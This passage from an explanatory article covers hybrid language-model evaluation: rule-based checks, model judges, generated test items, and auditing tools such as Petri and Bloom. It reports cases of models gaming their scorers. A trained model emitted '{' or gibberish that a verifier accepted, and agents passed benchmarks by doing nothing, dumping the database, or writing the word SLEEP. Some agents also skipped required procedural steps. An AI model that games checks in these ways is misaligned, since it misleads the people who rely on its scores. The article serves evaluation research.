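# Hybrid evaluation of language models: combining rule-based checks with model-generated tests for capability and safety

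## The parts of a test and what makes a pipeline hybrid

A hybrid evaluation pipeline tests a language model using both fixed rules and another language model. In some tests, a program might fill in a question template and compare the reply with a stored answer. In others, a language model might write the questions or judge the replies. Developers use these pipelines to find out what a model can do and whether it does things it should not. They test both chatbots and agents, which are language models that act through software tools.

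### Input and scorer

Every test has an input and a scorer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. The test input is what the target model (the model under test) receives, which can be a question, a task, a conversation or a simulated environment. The scorer determines whether the target model passed, and it can be a program, a language model or a person.

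For example, an online shop might use an assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant has tools for looking up an order, checking a customer's identity, asking a manager for approval and issuing a refund. It needs a manager's approval to refund more than $100. A test input could be a message from a customer who wants $240 back for a broken chair, plus a mock database containing the order. The scorer could be a program that checks the database afterwards or a language model that reads the conversation. Their verdicts may differ, because the assistant can say that the refund is on its way when the database shows none. For this reason, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end.

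Many tests also need an answer key, the answer or condition that counts as correct. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the annotator, which labels the test data beforehand, from the evaluator, which assesses what the target model produces. Either can be a human or an AI system. Who wrote the test is therefore a separate question from what decides whether the model passed. Suppose a language model writes both the complaint about the chair and the key, "$240 refunded", and a program compares the key with the database. The program decides whether the model passed, and it returns the same verdict every time for the same output, even if a wrong key makes that verdict wrong.

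### The four combinations

Either rules or a language model can supply a test's input, and either can supply the verdict, which makes four combinations. A generator model is a language model that writes test inputs, answer keys or checking programs. A model judge is a language model that scores outputs, while a rule-based check scores them by a fixed procedure. Questions that people write by hand are grouped with templates here because no language model helps write them.

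The oldest arrangement pairs a template prompt with an exact-match check. A template is a fixed text with blanks, and *Building Evals* (Albert, 2024) describes inputs of this sort, in which the values in the blanks change from one test to the next. For example, a template can ask for a company's third-quarter revenue, with the company's name as the blank. Each question has one right figure, and a program can compare the reply with it. Some rule-based checks need only a condition, not an answer key. Garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, has templated prompts that ask for malware and counts an attack as successful if the response contains code. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Slack, Wang and colleagues) used it with 240 prompts, each sampled ten times.

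A test can also pair a template prompt with a model judge. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* uses the example of an application that takes a company's name, description, audience and tone and returns a motto and a colour palette. Rule-based code can't determine whether a motto suits a brand, so a judge model receives the description, audience and motto and returns a pass or fail with its reasons. In the same guide, ordinary code checks the motto's length and whether the colour contrast is at least 4.5 to 1.

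*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service benchmark, combines generated prompts with a rule-based check. Its 120 tasks come from six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. A language model helped write the tasks from cards on which the researchers had recorded legal obligations, and people reviewed the results. During a run, another language model plays the customer, beginning with a set opening message and then basing its replies on private facts about the case. Afterwards, a program inspects the business records. For example, if the customer wanted to dispute a payment, the records must contain a dispute whose fields match the facts.

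Yu and colleagues use the same conversations for the remaining combination, a generated prompt with a model judge, and change only the scorer. They give a language model the record of each run and a checklist that includes whether the agent made misleading promises.

All four are possible for the refund assistant:

| | Rule-based check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Template prompt | "Please refund order [number]." A program compares the amount refunded with the amount in the key. | The same message. A judge decides whether the assistant explained its decision clearly. |
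| Generated prompt | A generator model writes a long, muddled complaint. A program looks for an approval before any refund above $100. | The same complaint. A judge decides whether the assistant promised something that the shop's policy does not allow. |

### What counts as hybrid

A pipeline is hybrid when its suite, the whole collection of tests, uses more than one of these combinations. Other sources use the term differently. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, uses "hybrid evaluation strategy" to describe only its scoring, a weighted average of a rule-based score and a model judge's score. In Scale AI's *Test & Evaluation*, a hybrid method combines automated assessment with human evaluation.

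Hybrid evaluation is different from using a model as a judge, though people often confuse the two. Using a model judge determines only how answers are scored. A suite of a thousand handwritten questions, all scored by one language model, is not hybrid because it combines a single source of questions with a single scoring method. A suite can also be hybrid without a model judge, for example if half of it consists of templates scored by exact match and the other half consists of generated conversations that a program checks.

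The confusion matters in practice because a language model fails differently as a judge than as a test generator. A judge can misjudge a good reply to a sound test. A generator can write an impossible test, such as a refund request for an order missing from the mock database, and even a correct checking program will then record a failure. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts would reveal the judge's error, but it might not reveal the missing order, which someone has to find by inspecting the test.

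### Origins

The idea of generating test questions by machine comes from psychological testing, where it is called automatic item generation. John R. Bormuth first described it in the 1960s. A test specialist writes an item model, which is a template with replaceable parts, and an algorithm generates a family of questions from it. Specialists distinguish "radicals", the structural features that affect a question's difficulty, from "incidentals", the surface features that should not. In an arithmetic problem, the number of steps would be a radical and the shopper's name an incidental. Questions that differ only in their incidentals, called clones, should be about equally hard, so different candidates can receive different ones. Lower cost was another attraction, since an algorithm can write questions much faster than a specialist. More recently, test developers have used neural networks, including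 GPT models, to write the questions.

Slack and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made an early proposal to combine rule-based and model-generated material in language model tests, in a report that Scale Labs' list of papers dates to 5 October 2023. Their conclusion describes the mixture as serving both capability and safety, but the body of the report proposes it only for safety tests, arguing that templates work poorly for long conversations. In their safety experiments, they used only rule-based prompts. For the capability tests, people wrote the prompts, and GPT-4 and human annotators did the scoring.

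### Capability and safety

A capability evaluation tests the best a model can do with help such as good instructions and suitable tools. A safety evaluation tests how often, and under what conditions, a model does something harmful or forbidden. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes a closely related distinction between capabilities, what a system can do, and propensities, what it tends to do. For example, the refund assistant may be able to ask a manager for approval but fail to do so.

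Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into a formula. They start from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that relates a person's ability to the difficulty of a question. Its standard model gives the probability of success as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the test taker, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the transition between failing and passing, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. A tendency behaves differently, since a model can have too much of it or too little. The researchers therefore multiply two such curves:

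P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range suitable for the task, and A rescales the curve so that its peak is 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ability model. For the refund assistant, the tendency might be caution about issuing refunds. With too little caution, it refunds $240 without asking anyone, and with too much, it refuses a $60 refund the customer is owed.

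To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that were deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer would point to a tendency rather than a lack of ability. They then pushed models from six families towards or away from traits such as risk aversion. Their estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendency and ability together predicted it better than either alone. Because the researchers induced these tendencies themselves and measured them on simple questions, the result is stronger evidence for the distinction between tendency and ability than for any forecast of how an agent will behave in practice.

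In a capability evaluation, a success is more informative than a failure, while the reverse is true in a safety evaluation. When a model fails a capability test, the cause may be a poor prompt, a missing tool or a faulty task rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most likely cause is a broken task. A success shows that the model has the ability, provided the scorer was right and luck is an unlikely explanation. In a safety evaluation, a single unapproved refund proves that the assistant can break the rule under those conditions, whereas a single run without a violation proves very little.

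Two common statistics are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. With a success rate of 75% per attempt and three independent attempts, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k is suited to testing whether a model can do a task at all, and pass^k to testing a rule the model must never break. Safety evaluations often report a harm rate, the share of trials in which the scorer counts the output as harmful. Even a 1% harm rate would mean about ten unapproved refunds over 1,000 similar conversations.

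The same evaluation can address both capability and safety. A test of whether a model can write working malware is a capability evaluation by its method, even if it is run for safety reasons.

### False passes and false fails

For the refund assistant, the capability is resolving the request, and the safety requirement is following the $100 rule. An assistant that pays the $240 immediately resolves the request but breaks the rule, while one that refuses every large refund follows the rule but doesn't help the customer with the broken chair.

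The two requirements also call for different evidence. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. This works well for the capability, but for the approval rule the scorer has to examine the order of events, because $240 leaves the shop's account in the same way whether or not a manager agreed first. In tests by Yu and colleagues, which covered seven models and 840 runs, 69.3% of the runs reached the correct final state, but only 13.8% also satisfied the checks on procedure.

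Scorers sometimes accept wrong or unsafe outputs (false passes) and reject correct or safe ones (false fails).

| | False pass | False fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: resolving the request | The assistant announces a refund but issues none, and the scorer accepts the announcement. The score overstates its ability. | The assistant reports the right amount as "$240", and a program rejects it because the key reads "240.00". The score understates its ability. |
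| Safety: keeping the $100 rule | The scorer finds a manager's approval in the record and accepts the refund, although the approval came afterwards. The harm rate is too low. | The manager approved the refund beforehand, but a program flags every amount above $100. The harm rate is too high. |

The last of these errors is easy to make. Anthropic describes a support task much like this one, in which the assistant must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. If a shop copied that limit without adding an exception for approved refunds, its scorer would penalise correct behaviour.

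In reports on attacks, "success" means that the attack succeeded and the target model failed. If Garak counts a response containing code as a successful attack but the code was harmless, the result is a false fail.

Yu and colleagues use "false-pass" more narrowly, for a run that reaches the right final state but fails the procedural checks. By that definition, 80.1% of the runs with a correct outcome were false passes. The figure depends on the procedural checks being right, and a model judge makes some of them. The researchers also caution that a false pass does not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

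Sometimes people can't say whether the scorer erred until they agree on what the test was for. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result. The fail is wrong if the task tests whether the model can solve a traveller's problem, but if it tests whether the model keeps to the airline's policy, the verdict depends on whether the policy's wording or its purpose counts.

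## What rule-based checks decide and where they err

The errors a rule-based check makes depend largely on what it inspects. This can be the text of a reply, the structure of that text, a value computed from it, or the state of an environment after the run.

### Text

An exact-match check tests whether a reply, or a part extracted from it, is identical to the answer key. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital". If either sentence is the key, the check rejects the other, which is a false fail. False passes are rarer because few wrong replies match the key by accident, but a lucky guess can match a single-digit key.

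A keyword check tests only whether the reply contains a certain string, and a pattern check tests whether part of it has a certain form, such as a dollar sign followed by digits. Both allow extra words, which can reverse the meaning. If the keyword is "refund issued", the reply "I can't find any refund issued for this order" passes. A pattern check can also reject a correct answer, such as "240 dollars" when the pattern requires a dollar sign.

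Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise designers to handle negation and to make sure an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. They found that an agent could pass this way in 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks. In those tasks, the scorer searched the agent's reply for text copied from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database passed.

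Some programs also expect a particular format, for example that the final answer follows the word "Answer:". Zhu and colleagues treat a rejection for not following the format as a genuine failure if the task stated the format, and as a false fail if it did not.

### Structure

A structure check decides whether an output has the required form. A parser, a program that turns text into data, tries to read the output, and a schema specifies the fields the data must contain and their types. Suppose the refund assistant has to report each refund in JSON, a common text format for data, with an order number and an amount. A record with the amount 2400 instead of 240 satisfies the schema, so the check gives a false pass if the shop uses it to test whether refunds are correct. If the assistant writes "Here is the record you asked for" before a correct record, the parser fails.

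The second verdict is a false fail if the test is meant to measure whether the assistant can work out the right amount. But the verdict is right if the shop's accounting software has to read the record, because the extra sentence would cause trouble there too.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) identifies a limit of rule-based checks that inspect only the form of an agent's report. Passing such a check demonstrates "self-report compliance", meaning that the agent reported in the required form, but the report may still be false.

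### Computed values

Many answers can be written in several correct ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Mathematical benchmarks therefore use programs that extract the final answer, convert it to a standard form and check whether it equals the answer key. These programs still reject some correct answers. In one geometry problem, the program rejected a model's answer of 45° when the key was π/4, which is the same angle in radians.

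Rule-based checks can also pass wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would produce this error.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three widely used rule-based checking programs err. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and had language models write two responses to each problem, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the answer key or not. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a general-science collection, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.93).

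The researchers compared the programs' verdicts with these labels on responses from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When a program accepted a mathematical answer, it was right about 99% of the time or more. Recall, the share of correct answers that the program accepted, was lower:

| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
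| Verl (mainly compares strings) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (interprets notation) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (interprets notation) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Recall also fell as the models answering the questions became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. The drop in recall can distort a ranking. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and the program accepts 95% of its correct answers, while a better model answers 75% correctly but the program accepts only 86% of them. The weaker model would rank higher, with a score of 66.5% against 64.5%.

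Huang and colleagues then tried language models as verifiers during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model being trained for each answer the verifier accepts. They checked answers with rules first and passed only the rejected ones to a small language model. The model trained this way averaged 57.3 across benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the one trained with rules alone.

Next, they trained the small verifier to recognise more correct answers. It did better on labelled examples, but after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the rewards it gave surged while GPT-4o's scores for the same answers did not. The model being trained had begun to produce a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

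To see how common this weakness was, the researchers paired 471 problems with 13 types of nonsense or manipulative answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, accepted 29.7% of the answers made of empty symbols, while the much larger general model Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. But larger models were not always harder to fool, as the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 37.8% of another type of answer. The two most robust verifiers give a verdict without writing out their reasoning.

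These results are a stronger argument against using model verifiers in training than in evaluation. A verifier that accepts "{" as a correct answer does little harm in evaluation, because ordinary models rarely produce it, but reinforcement learning will reward a model that does. The missed correct answers affect evaluation directly, because they lower the score of any model that writes its answers in an unexpected form.

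Later studies agree that rules for checking mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, but their estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In another audit they cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but mathematically identical answers, so a benchmark score can depend on a checker setting that few readers would think to ask about.

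The lowest recall comes from *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark built on textbooks and olympiad problems. Its rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and a language model accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. If the language model was right, the rules recognised fewer than 30% of the correct answers. *StudyBench* assumes, without checking, that all 739 acceptances were correct.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some support for that assumption. In an audit of 400 responses, a strict symbolic checker produced no false passes. A standard rule of thumb is that when an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, so false passes probably make up less than 0.75% of responses here.

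### The final state of an environment

A state check compares the database, files or sent messages at the end of a run with an expected state. For the broken chair, it would check for a $240 refund on the right order. It ignores the wording of the reply, so it avoids the formatting errors above. However, it doesn't show how the environment reached that state, or whether the agent did anything.

The best-known false pass of this kind comes from τ-bench. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, so the expected final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that printed the whole database passed 40% of the airline tasks and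 9.6% of the retail tasks.

Repeated trials don't expose the problem. The idle agent scores 38% on pass^k for every k because it does nothing in each trial and so passes the same tasks every time.

A check that passes an agent that does nothing is a problem even if nobody would deploy such an agent, because a real agent that misunderstands the request or crashes halfway also leaves the database unchanged and passes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) makes a more general argument. It found 24 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab that an agent could pass by a shortcut. Several agents completed such tasks without the shortcut, but the benchmark remains unsound because the next agent may take it.

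The impossible tasks are worth keeping because a customer-service agent needs to recognise requests it can't grant. The scorer could require evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and informed the customer. A benchmark could also report the impossible tasks separately. The idle agent would then score 100% on them and 0% on the rest.

Some checks that appear to inspect a system's state inspect only text about it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause with the command SLEEP and infers its contents from the delay. The scorer searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

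*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a similar gap in MedAgentBench, which simulates work with medical records. When an agent tries to write to a record, the environment reports success but changes nothing, and the scorer grades the agent's message. The benchmark's maintainers had documented that no write takes place, but the agent still receives a false confirmation, and the scorer relies on it.

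False fails occur when an agent reaches a valid result that the designers did not foresee. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The reviewers judged that 15.3% of the failure scores were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had completed the task but the scorer had rejected the result. In 4.7%, the task itself was broken. For example, one task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

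The rate of wrong rejections differed considerably between benchmarks. In OSWorld, where agents operate desktop software, the state checks wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs. In WebArena, which relies partly on matching text, the scorer wrongly rejected 5 of 23. Dong and colleagues found no wrong rejections among 24 runs in WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records. There are probably fewer unforeseen ways to fill in a specified field than to edit a document, but with only 24 runs, WorkArena's true error rate could still be around 12%. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't measure how often these benchmarks pass an agent that failed.

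### Repeatability and validity

A rule-based check is repeatable if it always returns the same verdict for the same output. It is valid for a given purpose if its verdicts track the quality being tested. A checker that accepts off-by-one answers is repeatable, but it isn't valid for testing correctness because it consistently passes those wrong answers.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tests repeatability and validity separately. For repeatability, it reruns a task from the same random seed and requires a bit-identical result. For validity, it gives the scorer forged outputs of known quality and requires the scorer to separate the good from the bad.

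A rule-based check can stop giving repeatable results even if its rule never changes. OSWorld's scorers looked for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke when the websites changed their layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this understated one agent's performance on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Safety tests are harder cases because a rule can't easily define harm. A common shortcut is to detect refusals by keyword. Suppose a test asks the target model to write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. The scorer counts the reply as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry" or "I can't help", and as harmful otherwise.

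If a check detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a reply that begins "I'm sorry you're having trouble reaching your customers, here is a draft" and continues with the requested fraudulent email is a false pass. An empty reply and one that says "That would be fraud, and I won't write it" are both false fails, because neither contains an apology. If a developer retrains a model to decline without apologising, its measured harm rate will rise although its behaviour is no more harmful than before. In a test of excessive caution, the same phrase list would produce a false fail by counting "I'm sorry your chair arrived broken, I've refunded the $240" as a refusal.

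The other shortcut is Garak's rule that any code in a reply counts as a successful attack. The rule fails a model for writing harmless code, such as a script that detects malware, and passes a model that explains in prose how to build the malware. It correctly detects whether a reply contains code, but that doesn't show whether the reply is harmful.

A larger sample does not correct such errors. Let h be the true harm rate, p the share of harmful outputs that the check accepts and f the share of safe outputs that it rejects. The measured harm rate is then, on average,

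h(1 − p) + (1 − h)f.

When real harm is rare, false fails can make up most of the failures a safety check reports. If 2% of outputs are harmful, and the check misses 30% of those and rejects 5% of the safe ones, the measured rate is 1.4% + 4.9% = 6.3%. Sampling each prompt repeatedly, as Slack and colleagues did with Garak, reduces the effect of chance, but the result would still settle at 6.3%, about three times the true rate. If the developer then eliminated the harmful behaviour, the measured rate would fall only to 5%.

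The formula assumes that p and f are the same for every model. That is unlikely with keyword checks, because their results depend on how often a model apologises or includes code. Two equally safe models can therefore receive different harm rates.

A tester could quickly expose both shortcuts by writing sample outputs and seeing which ones the check accepts. The samples would include an apology followed by a harmful answer, a refusal without an apology, a harmless script, and a harmful explanation in prose.

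Designers can sometimes also make the output easier to check with a rule. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of an assistant that draws charts and replies only in JSON. If a user asks for passwords, the assistant should reply with the type "blocked" and an empty list of items. A program can check both without looking for an apology, and a reply that is labelled "blocked" but lists the passwords fails. This works because the assistant has only a few permitted kinds of reply, so it would not work for a chatbot that answers in free text.

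### The case for rules first

Badagi and colleagues recommend rules wherever a program can verify an output and model judges only for outputs that require judgement. Cost is one reason. By Commey's rough estimates, drawn from earlier studies, 1,000 exact-match checks cost about one cent and take seconds, while a model judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours, and human evaluation costs over $1,000 and takes days. A team can therefore rerun automated checks after every change to a prompt and look for drops in performance before release. In Commey's own tests, adding generic rules to the user's prompt reduced one model's score on citing and using source documents from 26 out of 30 cases to 9.

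Anyone can also inspect a rule. After Zhu and colleagues read how CVE-Bench detected the SLEEP attack, they could explain the false passes and repair the check. Rules are more accurate than models at checking properties that a program can count. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked to verify a word limit, tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them.

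A model judge may add little when the evidence is a record of actions. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, compared a program's verdicts with those of two language models on 97 runs. Both models agreed with the program every time on whether the agent had used an account tool before verifying the caller's identity. For requirements written in ordinary prose, a model judge and the program agreed in only 76 of 88 cases. Agreement doesn't prove that either was right, but it suggests that the program, which costs less to run, would have been enough for the account tool check.

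The main objection to putting rules first is that they cover only a selected part of what matters. A team that prefers rules will tend to choose tasks with short, checkable answers, and rules quickly become less reliable on other tasks. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face program recognised about 93% of correct answers in mathematics but 47% in general science. There may be no adequate rule for the properties that matter most in a refund conversation, such as whether the assistant misled the customer.

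Part of the objection concerns rules that nobody wrote. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that manage cloud computing systems. When asked to secure exposed data, the agent completed the task in all three runs but scored only 33% for carrying out its checks before acting. Three runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a program can detect the wrong order by reading the log. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) drew on a larger body of evidence and also found violations of procedure, in 27% to 78% of the successes that agent benchmarks reported.

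The shop can address gaps of this kind by adding rules, including rules about the order of actions. But rules can't determine whether an explanation was misleading, so the shop would need a model judge or a person for that. Starting with rules is sensible as long as the shop doesn't treat a high score on the checkable part as evidence about the rest. That inference would require performance on the two parts to be correlated, and the agents that finished their tasks while breaking procedure are evidence that it often isn't.

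## How language models write test cases

A scorer can assess only the situations that the test inputs create. If the shop wants to know how its refund assistant treats confused or impatient customers, it needs messages like theirs, and a template that varies only the order number won't produce them. A generator model can write these messages from a description of what the shop wants to test. It can also write questions based on a document, such as the refund policy, or play the customer and answer each of the assistant's replies.

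### Items written to a description

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) used language models to write entire evaluations. One model writes questions to fit a description of a behaviour, a second model filters out those that fit badly, and people check the results. For the shop, the description might be "agrees with customers who misremember the refund policy". The first model would write several hundred mistaken claims about the policy, the second would discard any that were true, and staff would check the rest.

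*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) describes such tests as cheap and easy to replicate but hard to interpret, because the questions lack a common structure. If the assistant fails on 30% of several hundred loosely related messages, the shop can't tell whether the cause is the customer's tone, the size of the refund or the wording of the claim.

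Gandhi and colleagues therefore fixed the structure themselves and had a model supply only the content. Their benchmark, BigToM, tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. It starts from a causal template, a sequence of linked events in which a person wants something, sees an object in a certain state and forms a belief about it. Then something changes the object, and the person either notices or doesn't. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk.

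The prompt lists the parts of the template in order, with a short definition of each, and includes instructions to vary the settings and use uncommon names. The researchers added three finished examples. GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) then wrote one sentence for each part, including one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she doesn't.

The researchers built the tests by choosing which sentences to include. If a test includes the sentence in which Noor sees the swap, the right answer is that she believes the jug holds almond milk; with the other sentence, the right answer is that she believes it holds oat milk. The choice of sentence therefore determines the answer, and nobody has to work it out afterwards. In the terms of automatic item generation, Noor and the milk are incidentals, while whether she sees the swap is a radical. The researchers filled in 200 templates and made 25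 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 items.

A model that overlooks the swap will say that Noor believes the jug holds oat milk, which happens to be right in the version where she didn't see the swap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore counted that version as passed only if the model also passed the one in which she saw it. The hardest items required the model to infer a person's belief from an action. On these, without examples to follow, GPT-4 passed 86% of the versions in which the person knew about the change and 53% of those in which the person didn't, but it passed both versions only 40% of the time.

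Two of the researchers checked 100 of the filled-in templates. One judged that 92% followed the intended structure, and the other judged that 96% did. About 3% of the stories contained common-sense errors. Even with a fixed template, then, someone still has to read what the model wrote, but reading one filled-in template checks the material for 25 items.

### Questions drawn from documents

A generator that works only from a description may invent facts. If it also has a document, it can take the content of each question from the text and use the text to support the answer key.

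Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, ask the generator to analyse a passage and then return a question, a brief explanation of the answer and a short correct answer. The prompt requires the explanation to be taken word for word from the passage. The question must not give away its answer or use phrases such as "according to the document", and an expert in the subject must be able to answer it without seeing the passage.

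Requiring that an expert be able to answer the question without reading the passage affects what the test measures. "Why do shops require a second person to approve large refunds?" meets this requirement, so a tester can ask it without showing the model the passage, to find out what the model already knows about retail. "How large a refund can the assistant issue without approval?" does not, because even a retail expert would need to read this shop's policy. That question is more useful for testing whether a model can find a fact in a text.

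*YourBench* (2025) also generates questions and answers from documents, and it has the generator cite the text that supports each answer. A program then searches the source for the citation using fuzzy string matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are and so tolerates small differences such as a missing comma. *YourBench* compared generators by how closely their citations matched the source on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several models with publicly available weights did well, and the relatively small Qwen2.5 32B produced highly accurate citations at much lower cost than the best models.

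This is a rule-based check on the generator, separate from whatever scores the target model. It can catch an invented quotation, but not a genuine one that fails to support the answer. For example, the generator might correctly quote the policy that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, but give "$100" as the answer to "What is the largest refund a customer can receive?" The quotation would pass the check, but the answer key would be wrong because a manager can approve a larger refund.

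A generator can also write the document itself. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tests how well software sorts and finds library documents. For the newer part of the collection, a specification sets each document's subject, genre, audience, region and length before a language model writes the text. The specification then serves as the answer key, so no model has to label the text afterwards, but the key is right only if the model that wrote the text followed the specification.

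Bommarito's filters reject refusals, near-duplicates, documents that miss their assigned topics and documents that state their own labels. The first version of the label filter flagged 15% to 20% of the documents, mostly wrongly, because it counted any use of a label's words as stating the label. Keyword checks used to score replies have the same weakness. Bommarito narrowed the filter to labels presented as labels, for example in a heading, and it then flagged fewer than 0.5% of the newer documents.

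One of the generators returned no document in 14.6% of calls, mostly when asked for a short text. Bommarito raised the output limit and removed the affected records. A tester who dropped failed calls without looking at them could end up with too few short documents in the test.

### Interactive tests

Prewritten messages work poorly for testing a conversation because later messages may not fit the assistant's replies. For example, if the assistant refuses a refund, it makes no sense for the customer's next message to be "Thanks, when will the money arrive?" An auditor model solves this problem by writing each message after seeing the previous reply.

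Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this kind. A person first writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph that describes the scenario, the tools the target model should have and the auditor's strategy. For the shop, the person could describe a customer with a broken chair and a manager who is slow to reply, and ask the auditor to find out whether the assistant issues the refund without waiting for the manager.

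The auditor then writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, and plays the customer. It also invents the tools and their results, so when the target looks up the order, the auditor makes up a record. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply and let the target continue, a technique called prefilling.

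Finally, a model judge reads the transcript. It first extracts relevant quotations, then uses them to write a summary and justify its scores. Anthropic found that this order greatly reduced the number of details the judge invented. In the first version of Petri, the judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

An auditor's own behaviour can spoil a test. Early versions often gave up after one refusal or pressed the target until it complied. When Anthropic tested whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know, so the test measured whether the target would follow a suggestion. Anthropic reduced these problems by rewriting the auditor's prompt, but some models remained unreliable auditors. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target about 10% of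 the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts.

Petri relies on people for the scenarios because, in Anthropic's experience, models are poor at inventing realistic ones but good at varying an existing one. Bloom, a second tool, automates more of this work. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, start from a description of a behaviour and, if available, some example transcripts. The tool then works in four stages:

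1. **Understanding.** A model explains how the behaviour might show itself and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
3. **Rollout.** An auditor model runs each scenario, playing the user and the tools, until the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

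Gupta and colleagues define the elicitation rate as the share of conversations that score at least 7. If the behaviour is harmful, this is a harm rate. They used the tool to test 16 models for four behaviours, including a tendency to encourage users' delusions. For each model and behaviour, they ran three sets of 100 conversations.

Both tools are weak at testing whether a model completed a task. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be capable enough. A state check can't help when the auditor has made up the database, but a program could still check the order of the tool calls in the transcript.

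### How the developers validated Petri and Bloom

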